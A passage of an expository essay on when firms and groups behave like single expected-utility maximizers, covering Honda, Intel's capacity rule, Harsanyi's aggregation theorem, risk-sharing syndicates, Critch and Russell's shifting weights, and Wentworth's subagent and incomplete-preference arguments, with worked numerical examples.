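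The evidence that precedent guided the decision is weaker for the other case that Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron examine. In 1964 American Honda began to demand payment before it released motorcycles to dealers. Fujisawa had repeatedly made the same demand in Japan, but he dropped it for the Super Cub after one of his products failed. Kawashima could therefore have cited Fujisawa's example for either policy. Perhaps he followed the reason behind the earlier demand, or perhaps American Honda was popular enough by then to insist. The interviews contain no record of his reasoning on this decision.

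### Intel and the capacity rule

Intel was the first company to succeed with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. It thought of itself as "the DRAM company", according to Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991), and its strategy was to concentrate on memories. Intel sold microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, as a sideline for minor uses, and had not considered personal computers as a market.

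Intel's first finance director made a rule that scarce factory capacity be shared among products in proportion to their profit margins. Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006) describes monthly meetings at which production managers used forecasts of sales and margins to allocate capacity. If memories had a margin of 60% and microprocessors 20%, memories would get 75% of the capacity. If competition then cut the margin on memories to 10% while the margin on microprocessors rose to 50%, memories would get 17%. Most of the capacity would move to microprocessors without anyone at the meetings having to propose leaving the memory business.

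Japanese DRAM producers had more automated factories and made fewer defective chips, and prices fell. Intel's DRAM managers asked for factory capacity to be allocated by manufacturing cost, but senior management refused. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes how Intel's top managers still had not decided at the end of 1984 whether to give up DRAM. They decided to do so in 1985. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, reports that earnings fell to one cent a share that year and that Intel lost $173m the next. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, wrote in his memoir that by the time of the decision only one of the company's eight chip factories was still making memories. He recalled that the decision was so hard because "Intel still stood for memories" (quoted in Commoncog).

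The move into microprocessors was emergent in the sense that it was not part of the leaders' product plans, but the rule itself was deliberate. Its author wanted to keep Intel at the leading edge of technology, and senior managers upheld the rule when the DRAM group challenged it. In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, this was partly a process strategy, because leaders set the procedure that determined the products.

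Intel was also lucky that the products with the best current margins were the right ones to back. The same rule would have withheld resources from a promising product that earned little in its first years. A central plan can also hold back new products. As chief executive from 1987 to 1998, Grove replaced this internal competition with a strategy focused on personal computers, which was very successful but later made it harder for Intel to develop new businesses.

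### How projects from below become strategy

Joseph Bower, of Harvard Business School, found in 1970 that top managers in a large company had little to do with the content of investment projects. People close to the market or the factory noticed a need and drew up a proposal. A middle manager then decided whether to stake his reputation on it. By the time a proposal reached the top, its sponsors had settled most of the important questions, and the top managers usually approved it. They influenced the outcome earlier and less directly, by how they measured and rewarded the middle managers who chose which proposals to sponsor. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, top managers had formal authority over the projects but little real authority.

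Robert Burgelman, who studied Intel from the inside, developed this into a theory of competition among projects. In *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991), he distinguishes induced projects, which fit the current strategy, from autonomous projects, which fall outside it. At Intel, a better memory chip would have been an induced project, and the microprocessor was an autonomous one. Both kinds compete for money, people and capacity within the firm, much as firms compete in a market. If an autonomous project wins enough resources and customers, middle managers can persuade the leaders to change the official strategy to cover what the company is already doing.

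Burgelman's theory can make weak leaders look wise, because any outcome can be explained as the result of internal selection. The theory is more informative when the internal rules favour one project and the stated strategy favours another, as at Intel, because an observer can then see whether spending follows the rules or the strategy.

### Whether managers know the plan

In one survey, more than 400 chief executives ranked carrying out their plans as their biggest challenge. *Why Strategy Execution Unravels* (Sull, Homkes and Sull, 2015) finds that this is only partly because goals don't reach the people who need them. More than 80% of the managers surveyed for the paper said that their goals were few, specific and measurable and that they had the money to meet them. While 84% could rely on their boss and their direct reports all or most of the time, only 9% could always rely on colleagues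 in other units. One would expect this pattern in companies that are consistent within each chain of command but not as a whole.

Managers may not understand their organization's strategy as well as they say they do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *No One Knows Your Strategy*, by Donald Sull's team, describes a technology company where 97% of senior leaders said they clearly understood its priorities. When the chief executive asked them to list the five priorities, only a quarter could name three, and a third could not name any. London Business School's *Two thirds of senior managers can't name their firm's top priorities* reports a similar result from a survey by Sull and Homkes.

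Asking managers to recall the plan's priorities is a crude test of whether they follow it, however. A plant manager who has forgotten the list may still follow a budget that reflects it. Managers who can recite all five priorities may also not know which to sacrifice when they conflict, a question that mission statements leave open too. Managers' ignorance of the plan therefore shows that something else guides their decisions, but not whether those decisions depart from the plan.

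### From behaviour to goal

An outsider watching a company, or a group of AI agents that has fallen into a routine, can see its choices but not whether anyone planned them. Honda's advance from small motorcycles to large ones looked planned, but the people in charge say that at least its first years were not. Intel's leaders had a plan for memory chips while its factories were shifting to microprocessors.

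It does not help to check whether the choices fit a utility function, because Intel's rule fits one. Let mᵢ be the margin on product i and xᵢ its share of capacity. An agent that wanted the highest value of

Σ mᵢ × ln(xᵢ), summed over all products i,

would divide capacity exactly in proportion to margins. A little more capacity for product i adds mᵢ/xᵢ to the total per unit, and the best division makes this figure the same for every product. With margins of 60 and 20, shares of 75 and 25 give 0.8 for both. Presumably nobody at Intel ever wanted to maximize this sum. Nor is it profit, since a company that earned a fixed margin on every chip would give all its capacity to the best product until it ran out of customers.

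An observer can distinguish a goal from a stable rule only when the two call for different choices. Suppose Intel's accountants had moved some shared overhead from memories to microprocessors, so that the recorded margins changed from 10% and 50% to 25% and 35%. No cash would have changed hands. A company that pursued profit would have kept its production the same, but one that followed the rule of dividing factory capacity in proportion to margins would have raised memories' share from 17% to 42%. As with the two divisions, the test works only if the observer names the goal beforehand.

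Another test is whether the organization finds a new method when the old one stops working. Honda's American sales averaged 20,000 a month in 1965 but were heading for 2,000 a month by November 1966. Its American managers wanted to clear the unsold stock with large discounts. Fujisawa flew in, arranged more bank credit, slowed the factories in Japan, and pressed the engineers for new models, because he thought customers no longer wanted the old ones. Sales recovered, with larger motorcycles growing especially fast. A company that only repeated what had worked before would have kept promoting the Super Cub. But the response came largely from Fujisawa, so the episode is better evidence that he had a goal than that Honda would have kept it without him.

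Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron suggest asking, for each decision, who had the right to make it and what rule that person used. At Intel, the most useful evidence would be a record of the discussion in which senior managers refused to change the capacity rule. If they kept it because it was moving the factories toward the most profitable products, they were using the rule to pursue a goal, even while they still called Intel a memory company. If they kept it only because it was the established procedure, the rule determined what Intel did, and the good result was luck.

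## When a group of expected-utility maximizers is itself one

Economists and philosophers have also started from an organization's members instead of looking for a goal in its choices. They assume that every member is an expected-utility maximizer and ask what else must hold for the group to be one too. A team in Marschak and Radner's sense is an expected-utility maximizer because its members share a payoff and a prior. The question is harder to answer for groups whose members want or believe different things.

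### Members who agree on the probabilities

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known answer. His theorem has four premises.

- Each member's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
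- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes, all the weights are positive. The theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights.

The second premise assumes much of what one might hope to prove. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the weighted sum without it. The members choose one policy in advance to cover every later decision, and they can pick between policies at random. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. With two members, each policy is a point whose coordinates are their expected utilities. Random choices between two policies fill in the straight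 line between their points, so the whole set has no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the set's upper right edge, and through any point there one can draw a straight line with no part of the set beyond it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

For this to work, the members must settle all their choices at once. Suppose two partners choose on Monday between a plan worth 3 to the first partner only and a plan worth 1 to the second only. On Tuesday they choose between a plan worth 1 to the first only and a plan worth 3 to the second only. If the second partner gets his way on Monday and the first on Tuesday, they end up with 1 each. Each choice is Pareto-optimal on its own, but weighting the partners equally on both days would have given them 3 each.

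Some critics object that a weighted sum ignores fairness. If two equally deserving employees want one promotion, a sum with equal weights gives a coin toss the same value as giving the promotion to either of them. A group that strictly prefers the toss violates the independence condition. *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* allows members to care about how the group divides a payoff, and so to dislike unequal results. This answers only part of the objection, because the result is just as unequal after a toss.

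### Sharing a gamble

Harsanyi's members can disagree about anything, but the American economist Robert Wilson studied a narrower case, the syndicate, whose members take a risk together and divide the money. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), he found a special case in which the group acts as though it were one individual, and a year later he asked when this holds in general. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (1989), Pratt and Zeckhauser posed the problem by asking whether three oil companies that could buy a lease together must agree on how to divide the costs and revenues before they can decide whether to buy.

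Suppose the members are averse to risk, care only about their own money, agree on the probabilities and can't change the outcome by working harder. Whether they can decide first and divide later then depends on their risk tolerance, which is roughly the amount r at which a person is indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of winning r or losing r/2. They can do so if each member's risk tolerance at wealth w is bw + aᵢ, where aᵢ can differ between members but b is the same for all. Each member then takes a fixed fraction of every gain and loss, after fixed side payments. The group has a utility function of its own, and its risk tolerance at total wealth W is bW plus the sum of the aᵢ.

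In the simplest case b is zero, and each member has an exponential utility function, −e^(−x/τ), with a risk tolerance τ that doesn't change with wealth. Suppose Maria has a risk tolerance of $1m and Tom one of $3m, and they can take an even chance of winning $5m or losing $2m. The certainty equivalent in the table is the sure sum that a person thinks is as good as the gamble, which is −τ × ln(E[e^(−x/τ)]).

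| Who takes what | If they win ($m) | If they lose ($m) | Certainty equivalent ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, all of it | 5 | −2 | −1.31 |
| Tom, all of it | 5 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Maria, a quarter | 1.25 | −0.5 | +0.03 |
| Tom, three quarters | 3.75 | −1.5 | +0.10 |
| Maria, half | 2.5 | −1 | −0.34 |
| Tom, half | 2.5 | −1 | +0.27 |

Maria and Tom would each refuse the gamble alone. If Maria takes a quarter of it and Tom takes three quarters, both gain. Their gains total $0.13m, which is what the gamble would be worth to one person with a risk tolerance of $4m. If they share it equally, Maria loses more than Tom gains, so he can't pay her enough to agree.

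The ratio 1:3 follows from efficient sharing, which leaves no trade that would benefit both Maria and Tom. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to Maria as to Tom when they lose, but the same to both when they win, she can gain by giving up some winnings for protection against the loss, and he can gain by selling it to her. No such trade remains only if the ratio between their marginal utilities is the same in every outcome. With their exponential utilities, this requires Tom's payoff to change by $3 whenever Maria's changes by $1.

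When a group doesn't meet Pratt and Zeckhauser's condition, whether it should take a gamble can depend on how its wealth is divided. Suppose Maria still has a constant risk tolerance of $1m, but her new partner Lena has logarithmic utility, so her risk tolerance always equals her wealth. Together they have $10m, and they are considering an even chance of winning $1.1m or losing $0.9m. If Lena owns $8m, the pair's risk tolerance is about $9m, and the gamble is worth about $0.04m to them. If she owns only $2m, their risk tolerance is about $3m, and they should refuse.

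Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that all such groups will sometimes accept a random choice between two gambles even though they would refuse either one. They compare this with a couple choosing a vacation. One spouse wants to play tennis in the Bahamas and the other wants to shop in Paris, and each would rather stay home than take the other's trip. Suppose each trip is worth 3 to the spouse who wants it and −1 to the other, while staying home is worth 0 to both. They won't agree on either trip, but a coin toss between the two is worth 1 to each spouse. A single expected-utility maximizer who preferred staying home to either trip would refuse the toss. The effect is subtler in a syndicate, where each gamble may suit a different member's attitude to risk and a random choice between them balances the benefits.

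Even these groups share some of their members' attitudes to risk. If all the members are averse to risk, so is the group. If each member becomes more willing to take risks as she gets richer, so does the group as its wealth grows.

### Members who disagree about the probabilities

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, dropped the assumption that members hold the same beliefs. They required that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They also required that the group's choices always be Pareto-optimal, and that the group hold the same belief as its members when they all agree. The only procedures that meet these requirements take the group's beliefs from one member, whom Hylland and Zeckhauser call a dictator.

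Suppose a company gives its two directors equal weight, and the first thinks a boom has a probability of 0.8 while the second thinks it is 0.4. If the company adds up their expected utilities, the first director's utility is multiplied by 0.8 in a boom and 0.2 in a slump, and the second's by 0.4 and 0.6. The first director's wishes therefore count twice as much as the second's in a boom but a third as much in a slump. If one director likes new factories and the other likes cash, the company will rate a new factory against cash differently in the two cases, which no single utility function allows. The problem disappears only if the directors share the same probabilities or the same values, or if one of them has no weight.

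Mongin proves in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that when two members differ in both beliefs and values, a group that maximizes expected utility and follows their unanimous preferences must take both its beliefs and its values from one of them, the dictator. If the group must also side with one member when the other is indifferent, even dictatorship fails, because the group would be indifferent whenever the dictator is. With more than two members, the result holds only if their beliefs and values vary enough.

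A group can avoid the impossibility if it may value the same outcome differently in different states of the world. A weighted sum of the members' expected utilities can then always serve as the group's own expected utility. Mongin thinks this gives up too much, because the group's choices no longer reveal what probabilities it holds. When he used a theory in which choices do reveal the probabilities, he found versions of the impossibility again.

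#### Giving up some unanimous preferences

Other writers question whether a group should always follow a unanimous preference. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) adapts an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two gentlemen consider a duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The first gives winning a utility of 1 and losing −5, while the second gives winning 1 and losing 0. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. Both want to fight, with expected utilities of 0.10 and 0.85, but their beliefs conflict, since each expects to win.

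Gilboa and his co-authors therefore made the group follow unanimous preferences only where members agree on the probabilities that matter. Under this rule, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Dietrich points out that such a group handles new information badly. The gentlemen have these beliefs about three possible states:

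| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Suppose the gentlemen learn that the second man has no better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a group that started with the ordinary averages should give the first man a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of being stronger. But the gentlemen's own revised probabilities are 94% and 50%, which average 72%. With utilities averaged as well, the duel is worth 0.08 to the group at 83% and −0.19 at 72%. So the group would plan to fight if the second man had no better weapon, then refuse once it learned that he had none. Someone who knew this could offer the group a series of bets on which it was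 sure to lose.

A geometric average avoids the reversal. For two members with equal weight, it multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The group reaches 80% whether it averages before or after the news. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, averaging utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically is the only method that lets a group maximize expected utility and follow Bayes' rule while meeting two other conditions. The group's preferences must change smoothly with the members', and if the members agree on all probabilities, the group must be indifferent between two options whenever they all are.

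He limits the last condition to complete agreement because people can share a belief for opposite reasons. Some Britons might trust government advisers and think that leaving the European Union will hurt the economy because the advisers said so. Others might distrust the advisers and think the same because they believe the advisers denied it.

Before the news, Dietrich's group refuses a duel that both gentlemen want. Geometric averages, unlike ordinary ones, also have the problem that they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the gentlemen merge the two states in which the second man wins, the group's probability that the first man wins falls from 50.4% to exactly 50%.

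A syndicate can also act as a single expected-utility maximizer when its members disagree about probabilities. Pratt and Zeckhauser report that if every member has a constant risk tolerance, the members can bet with one another on the side, and the group then acts on a geometric average of their probabilities, weighted by risk tolerance. If Maria thinks a well has a 20% chance of striking oil and Tom thinks 60%, the pair acts as though the chance were 49%. This doesn't contradict Hylland and Zeckhauser, because the group's beliefs depend partly on its members' attitudes to risk. If the members disagree and don't all have constant risk tolerances, the group can again accept a random choice between gambles that it would refuse if offered either one alone.

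Wilson had concluded that when members' beliefs differ, a group needs linear sharing to have a utility function. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. It is necessary, however, if the group is to have a utility function whatever its members believe.

### Weights that follow the better forecaster

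Critch and Russell keep the requirement that Dietrich weakens and give up fixed weights instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

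No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. With equal weights, half a cake each is worth more in total than a whole cake for one of them. The robot gives Alice everything only if she has more than two thirds of the weight, and then it does so whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that after the robot has observed o, a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action with the highest value of

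Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(o) × Eᵢ(Uᵢ), summed over all members i,

where wᵢ is the member's starting weight, Pᵢ(o) is the probability she gave in advance to what the robot has seen, and Eᵢ(Uᵢ) is her expected utility by her own beliefs. Once the robot sees a red cake, equal starting weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. If members agree on all probabilities, the weights never move, and this becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum.

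The robot maximizes expected utility in an odd sense. It acts as though someone had secretly tossed a coin to decide whether the world works as Alice thinks and only her utility counts, or works as Bob thinks and only his counts. Seeing a red cake makes the first possibility more likely. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, notes that the shift in weights is algebraically similar to Bayesian updating but has a quite different meaning.

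The weights can change a lot. If Alice gives 60% to each of ten independent events and Bob gives 50%, and all ten happen, her weight relative to his grows about sixfold. A member who is often wrong gradually loses influence over the group's goals as well as its forecasts.

Whether this is desirable depends on whether one accepts unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs, as with the duel. Under any single probability of a red cake, the bet gives Alice and Bob an expected total of 30, while the even split gives them 40. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that the loser sticks to the policy after seeing the cake.

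### What a firm could satisfy

Managers of the same firm often have quite different attitudes to risk, so one unit may reject an investment that others would accept (Smith 2004, *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*). One rule of thumb for oil exploration sets a unit's risk tolerance at a quarter of its annual budget, or $100m for a unit with a $400m budget. Some consultants instead advise the whole firm to adopt one utility function, with a risk tolerance of about a sixth of the book value of its equity.

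Smith asks what risk tolerance the shareholders would want the firm to have. A shareholder who gets a fraction s of every gain and loss would want it to equal her own divided by s. If her tolerance is $100,000 and she has $10,000 in a company worth $10bn, she owns a millionth of it and would want it to have a tolerance of $100bn. Shareholders will differ, but if the firm respects their unanimous preferences, its tolerance must lie between the lowest and highest figures they would choose. Smith concludes that the firm's tolerance should be at least as large as its value if no shareholder has more than about 5% of her wealth in it.

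To allow for risk, one should subtract about σ²/(2τ) from a small gamble's expected profit, where σ is the gamble's standard deviation. For a project with a standard deviation of $20m, that is $2m for the exploration unit and at most $20,000 for the shareholders of a $10bn company. If the project's expected profit is $1m, the unit will turn it down even though all the shareholders want it. Smith thinks that most managers mean well but judge each gamble on its own, and that the way firms evaluate managers encourages this. Managers may also be protecting themselves, since their savings and careers often depend on one firm.

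Maximizing market value, as finance textbooks tell firms to do, isn't always what shareholders want either. In Smith's example, three shareholders who trade shares in an even chance of $5m or nothing arrive at a market price of $1.80m, although each of them would value the whole gamble at about $2.15m. A firm that maximized market value would take a sure $2m instead, though all three would prefer the gamble. The price is lower because it reflects what one more share of the gamble is worth to people who already hold some of the risk. Smith's model covers risks unrelated to the rest of the economy, and the conflict disappears if investors can hedge every risk in the market.

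For decisions that are small compared with its value, a public company can come close to meeting Harsanyi's conditions on behalf of its shareholders. As shareholders, they mostly want money, and diversification makes them nearly indifferent to the risk of any one project, so their different attitudes to risk hardly matter. Head office can also have everyone use the same forecasts, which would have kept the bank's two trading desks from betting against each other. This makes the forecaster a dictator over beliefs, in Hylland and Zeckhauser's terms, which people in a hierarchy may accept more readily than committee members would. Smith also assumes that the firm's preferences are complete, which rules out requiring every shareholder's agreement.

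Managers and other employees are much further from meeting the conditions. Their effort changes the results, and they care about more than money. They also keep renegotiating their influence over the firm's goals, as in Cyert and March's coalition, so the weights on their interests change for reasons other than the quality of their forecasts.

Firms can settle some disagreements by betting, as Alice and Bob do. Suppose the owner of a small company thinks its new product has an 80% chance of success, and the company's buyer thinks it has a 20% chance. A promise to pay $10m more if the product succeeds then has an expected value of $8m to the owner and an expected cost of $2m to the buyer. If the product succeeds and the buyer refuses to pay, the owner can sue. Two divisions of one company that made a similar bet over next year's budget generally couldn't go to court, as Williamson pointed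 out, so head office would have to make the loser pay.

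## Groups that cannot be exploited but have no utility function

Smith's firm can rank any two gambles because it doesn't need every shareholder's agreement. Many groups do need everyone's agreement for some decisions. A partnership may require a unanimous vote to admit a new partner, and a company may require both sales and engineering to approve a product change. Such a group may be unable to rank some pairs of options.

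### Two departments with a veto

Suppose a small company makes one product at a time, and each department can veto a change. The departments value the possible products as follows.

| Product | Sales | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Basic drill | 1 | 2 |
| Improved drill | 2 | 3 |
| Saw | 3 | 1 |

The company will replace the basic drill with the improved one, because both departments gain. But if it makes either drill, engineering will veto a change to saws, and if it makes saws, sales will veto a change to either drill. The company can't compare saws with either drill, so its preferences are incomplete. If it were indifferent between saws and basic drills, any small bonus for switching would make it switch, but here the veto would remain.

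No utility function fits these choices. If the saw had higher utility than the basic drill, the company would switch from basic drills to saws, and if it had lower utility, the company would switch from saws to basic drills. It does neither, so the two must have equal utility. By the same reasoning, the saw and the improved drill must have equal utility. The two drills would then have equal utility, but the company prefers the improved one.

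Wentworth (2019) pointed out in *Why Subagents?* that nobody can lead such a committee step by step into a loss, because every change it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before. The committee could pay to return to where it started, like Yudkowsky's diner, only if some member approved a step that made him worse off.

Wentworth, who works on AI safety, also argued the converse, that if a system chooses among finitely many options and its preferences are not circular, it can be described as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Describing the company takes two members, but more complicated preferences may need more. A single ranking of the products would be less accurate. From worst to best, both "basic drill, improved drill, saw" and "saw, basic drill, improved drill" agree with every change the company makes, but each also predicts some changes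 that the company would refuse.

What such a company makes can depend on its history. Two companies with identical departments might make different products for decades because one began with drills and the other with saws. Wentworth thinks financial markets behave similarly. The trades a market accepts depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, which depends on earlier trades.

He left open whether his argument extends to choices under uncertainty. Nau had already studied a closely related question in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006). He dropped completeness from a standard set of conditions for expected utility and found that a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers one gamble to another only when all of them agree, like members of a committee. Some of these utilities may assign the same outcome different values in different states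 of the world.

### A contract to give up vetoes

The vetoes can also make the company pass up a sure gain. Suppose it makes basic drills and can switch to saws now, and from saws to improved drills next year. Engineering vetoes the switch to saws, so the company keeps making basic drills. It has lost nothing, but both departments would rather make improved drills.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that members of such a group have a reason to prevent this. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) presents the resulting argument. In its example, John and David (Wentworth and Lorell themselves) share a pizza. From time to time they can swap it for another, and each can veto the swap. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are the same as those of sales for the basic drill, the improved drill and the saw, and John's are the same as those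 of engineering.

Suppose they start with plain cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The last three columns show how many of the 64 equally likely sequences of offers end with each topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Both keep their vetoes | Both give up a veto | David gives his up with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
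| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Before any offers arrive, John could promise never to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise never to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. John's expected utility would rise by 7/64 but David's by only 1/64, because they would end up with anchovy less often. If David valued anchovy at 3.6 instead of 3, the deal would lower his expected utility.

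Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When the two sign, they roll a die so that David's promise counts with probability 2/3, while John's always counts. Anchovy then comes up as often as before, and the only change is that three sequences in 64 end with pepperoni instead of mushroom. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain, however much David likes anchovy.

A utility function fits the pair's choices after the roll. If David's promise counts, they rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If it doesn't, they still won't swap pepperoni for anchovy or the reverse. But they now rank both above mushroom and below sausage, so pepperoni and anchovy can have the same utility without contradiction.

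The general argument has the same structure. Wentworth and Lorell call a group's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another and can't compare a third option with either. They argue that a randomized contract can then always move some probability from a worse option to a better one. If the group's preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them by giving the same number to options the group can't compare. Members who keep signing contracts that benefit them all will therefore stop only when the group has a utility function. Like the choice of weights in Harsanyi's theorem, the contract settles how the group will trade one member's wishes against another's. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument and hope that someone will make it rigorous.

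### Would a firm's departments sign?

The company's departments could make the same deal. Engineering would let the company move from basic drills to saws, and sales would let it move from saws to improved drills. Both will want this only if they have similar beliefs about what opportunities will arise. Suppose sales thinks that chances to start making saws will be rare and chances to stop will be common, while engineering thinks the opposite. Each then expects to give up a lot for very little, and there may be no choice of probabilities that satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal acceptable to both, but head office would have to enforce them, as with the two divisions' bet on next year's budget.

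The argument also makes the odd assumption that John and David look only one step ahead when they consider a swap but plan for the whole evening when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this makes sense if a designer sets the rules in advance for members who simply apply them. Firms often work that way, with a head office that writes approval rules and department heads who apply them case by case.

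If the members do look ahead at every step, they will value a product partly for what they could exchange it for later. That value changes with news and with the time remaining. So the contract would have to specify what to do after each piece of news, but real contracts are incomplete.

Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Once the company makes saws, sales has what it wants and gains by vetoing the move to improved drills. Engineering can't sue, so if it expects that veto, it will block the move to saws. Head office could hold sales to its promise, but a head office that can overrule a veto could also order the company to make improved drills. The contract matters most where nobody has that power, as in a partnership or a joint venture between two firms. Partners can sue over what they wrote down, but for anything else they have to rely on reputation, as in Kreps's model of trust.

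Wentworth and Lorell also assume that bargaining doesn't break down. John would prefer the contract in which both promises count, and David the randomized one, so they could disagree over which to choose even though both contracts are better than none. John and David also know each other's utilities, whereas two departments might not, and each would then have a reason to exaggerate how much a concession hurts. A reader's comment on *Why Not Subagents?* cites the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, some worthwhile trades can fail even if both are rational.

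When a decision can't be reversed, there may be nothing to trade. Another reader gives the example of two people on a desert island who expect a rescue boat with room for one. Neither will agree to let the other take the place, and whoever is left behind can't get a turn later. A firm that has to permanently close one of its two plants is in a similar position. Wentworth agreed that his argument may fail when some of the trades it relies on can never happen.

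Wentworth and Lorell say that if a group has unexploited gains, an outsider could earn money by arranging the contracts that capture them. In a firm, this is close to the job of Cyert and March's executive, who holds a coalition together with promises. Many organizations still keep their vetoes, perhaps because such deals are hard to arrange or because the vetoes do something the argument leaves out, such as catching mistakes.

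### Must a rational group complete its preferences?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that rationality requires complete preferences. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't show that an agent who violates their conditions will lose anything. Arguments that such an agent will lose depend on further assumptions about how it chooses.

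In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed a rule he calls Caprice. The group compares whole sequences of trades, rejects any sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. Under this rule, the company can't keep the basic drill if it could get the improved drill by trading for a saw first, but it may end up with either the improved drill or the saw. It never passes up a sure gain. It still has no utility function, because it reliably chooses the improved drill over the basic one but might choose either when comparing a saw with a drill.

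Wentworth replied that the group would have to know in advance which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the group could treat an uncertain trade as a gamble. Suppose the company thinks it has a 60% chance of being able to trade saws for improved drills, and plans to do so if it can. Switching to saws is then worth 2.4 to sales and 2.2 to engineering, compared with 1 and 2 for keeping the basic drill, so the company should switch. If the chance is 40%, switching is worth only 1.8 to engineering, less than keeping the basic drill. The company then has no preference between the two, so neither choice means passing up something it prefers.

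He also argued that signing a contract in advance helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose saws are just as likely to lead to a better drill as drills are to lead to a better saw, and the company can't tell which will happen. Whether it commits to saws, commits to drills or tosses a coin, it will miss a sure gain half the time. Wentworth noted that in examples like these the group is indifferent to the contract and has no reason to prefer its incomplete preferences. Thornley accepts a related point, that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep them.

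The Caprice rule protects the group as a whole but not every member. The company may switch from the basic drill to saws and stay there, even though engineering prefers the basic drill. If engineering can veto each step, it will block the first unless it trusts sales to approve the second. To follow the rule, the departments would have to give up their vetoes over single steps and jointly commit to a plan, which raises the same enforcement problem as Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

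*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies a similar rule. When an agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable, it avoids any that are worse than an option it had earlier. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its preferences. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell reached the opposite conclusion because their agents look only one step ahead and keep what they have by default. He also cautions that a single agent with gaps in its preferences is different from a group whose members bargain.

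Petersen addresses the worry that an agent following such a rule would gradually fill in its gaps as it makes more choices. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. Unexpected options may close some gaps, but he proves a limit on how many. Suppose the company's products fall into families, such as drills and saws, and it can compare any two products within a family but none across families. Then however many new products appear, it can still choose at least one from each family. The proof doesn't cover cases like the pizza, where both John and David rank sausage above two toppings that they can't compare.

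In a later exchange with Petersen, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that picking one of several acceptable plans doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick another if it faced the same choice again. Wentworth thought the important question was whether the gap in the agent's preferences would show in its behaviour. Both had a practical reason to care, because Thornley had proposed using such gaps to design an AI system that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would affect such a system.

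For someone watching a company, the disagreement is about what evidence to look for. A company that picks saws and sticks to its plan makes choices that fit a utility function with saws at the top. Its choices would depart from that function only if it faced the same decision again, with no commitment to its earlier plan, and sometimes picked drills. Few companies choose their main product that way more than once.

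## Which mechanisms work among instances of one AI model

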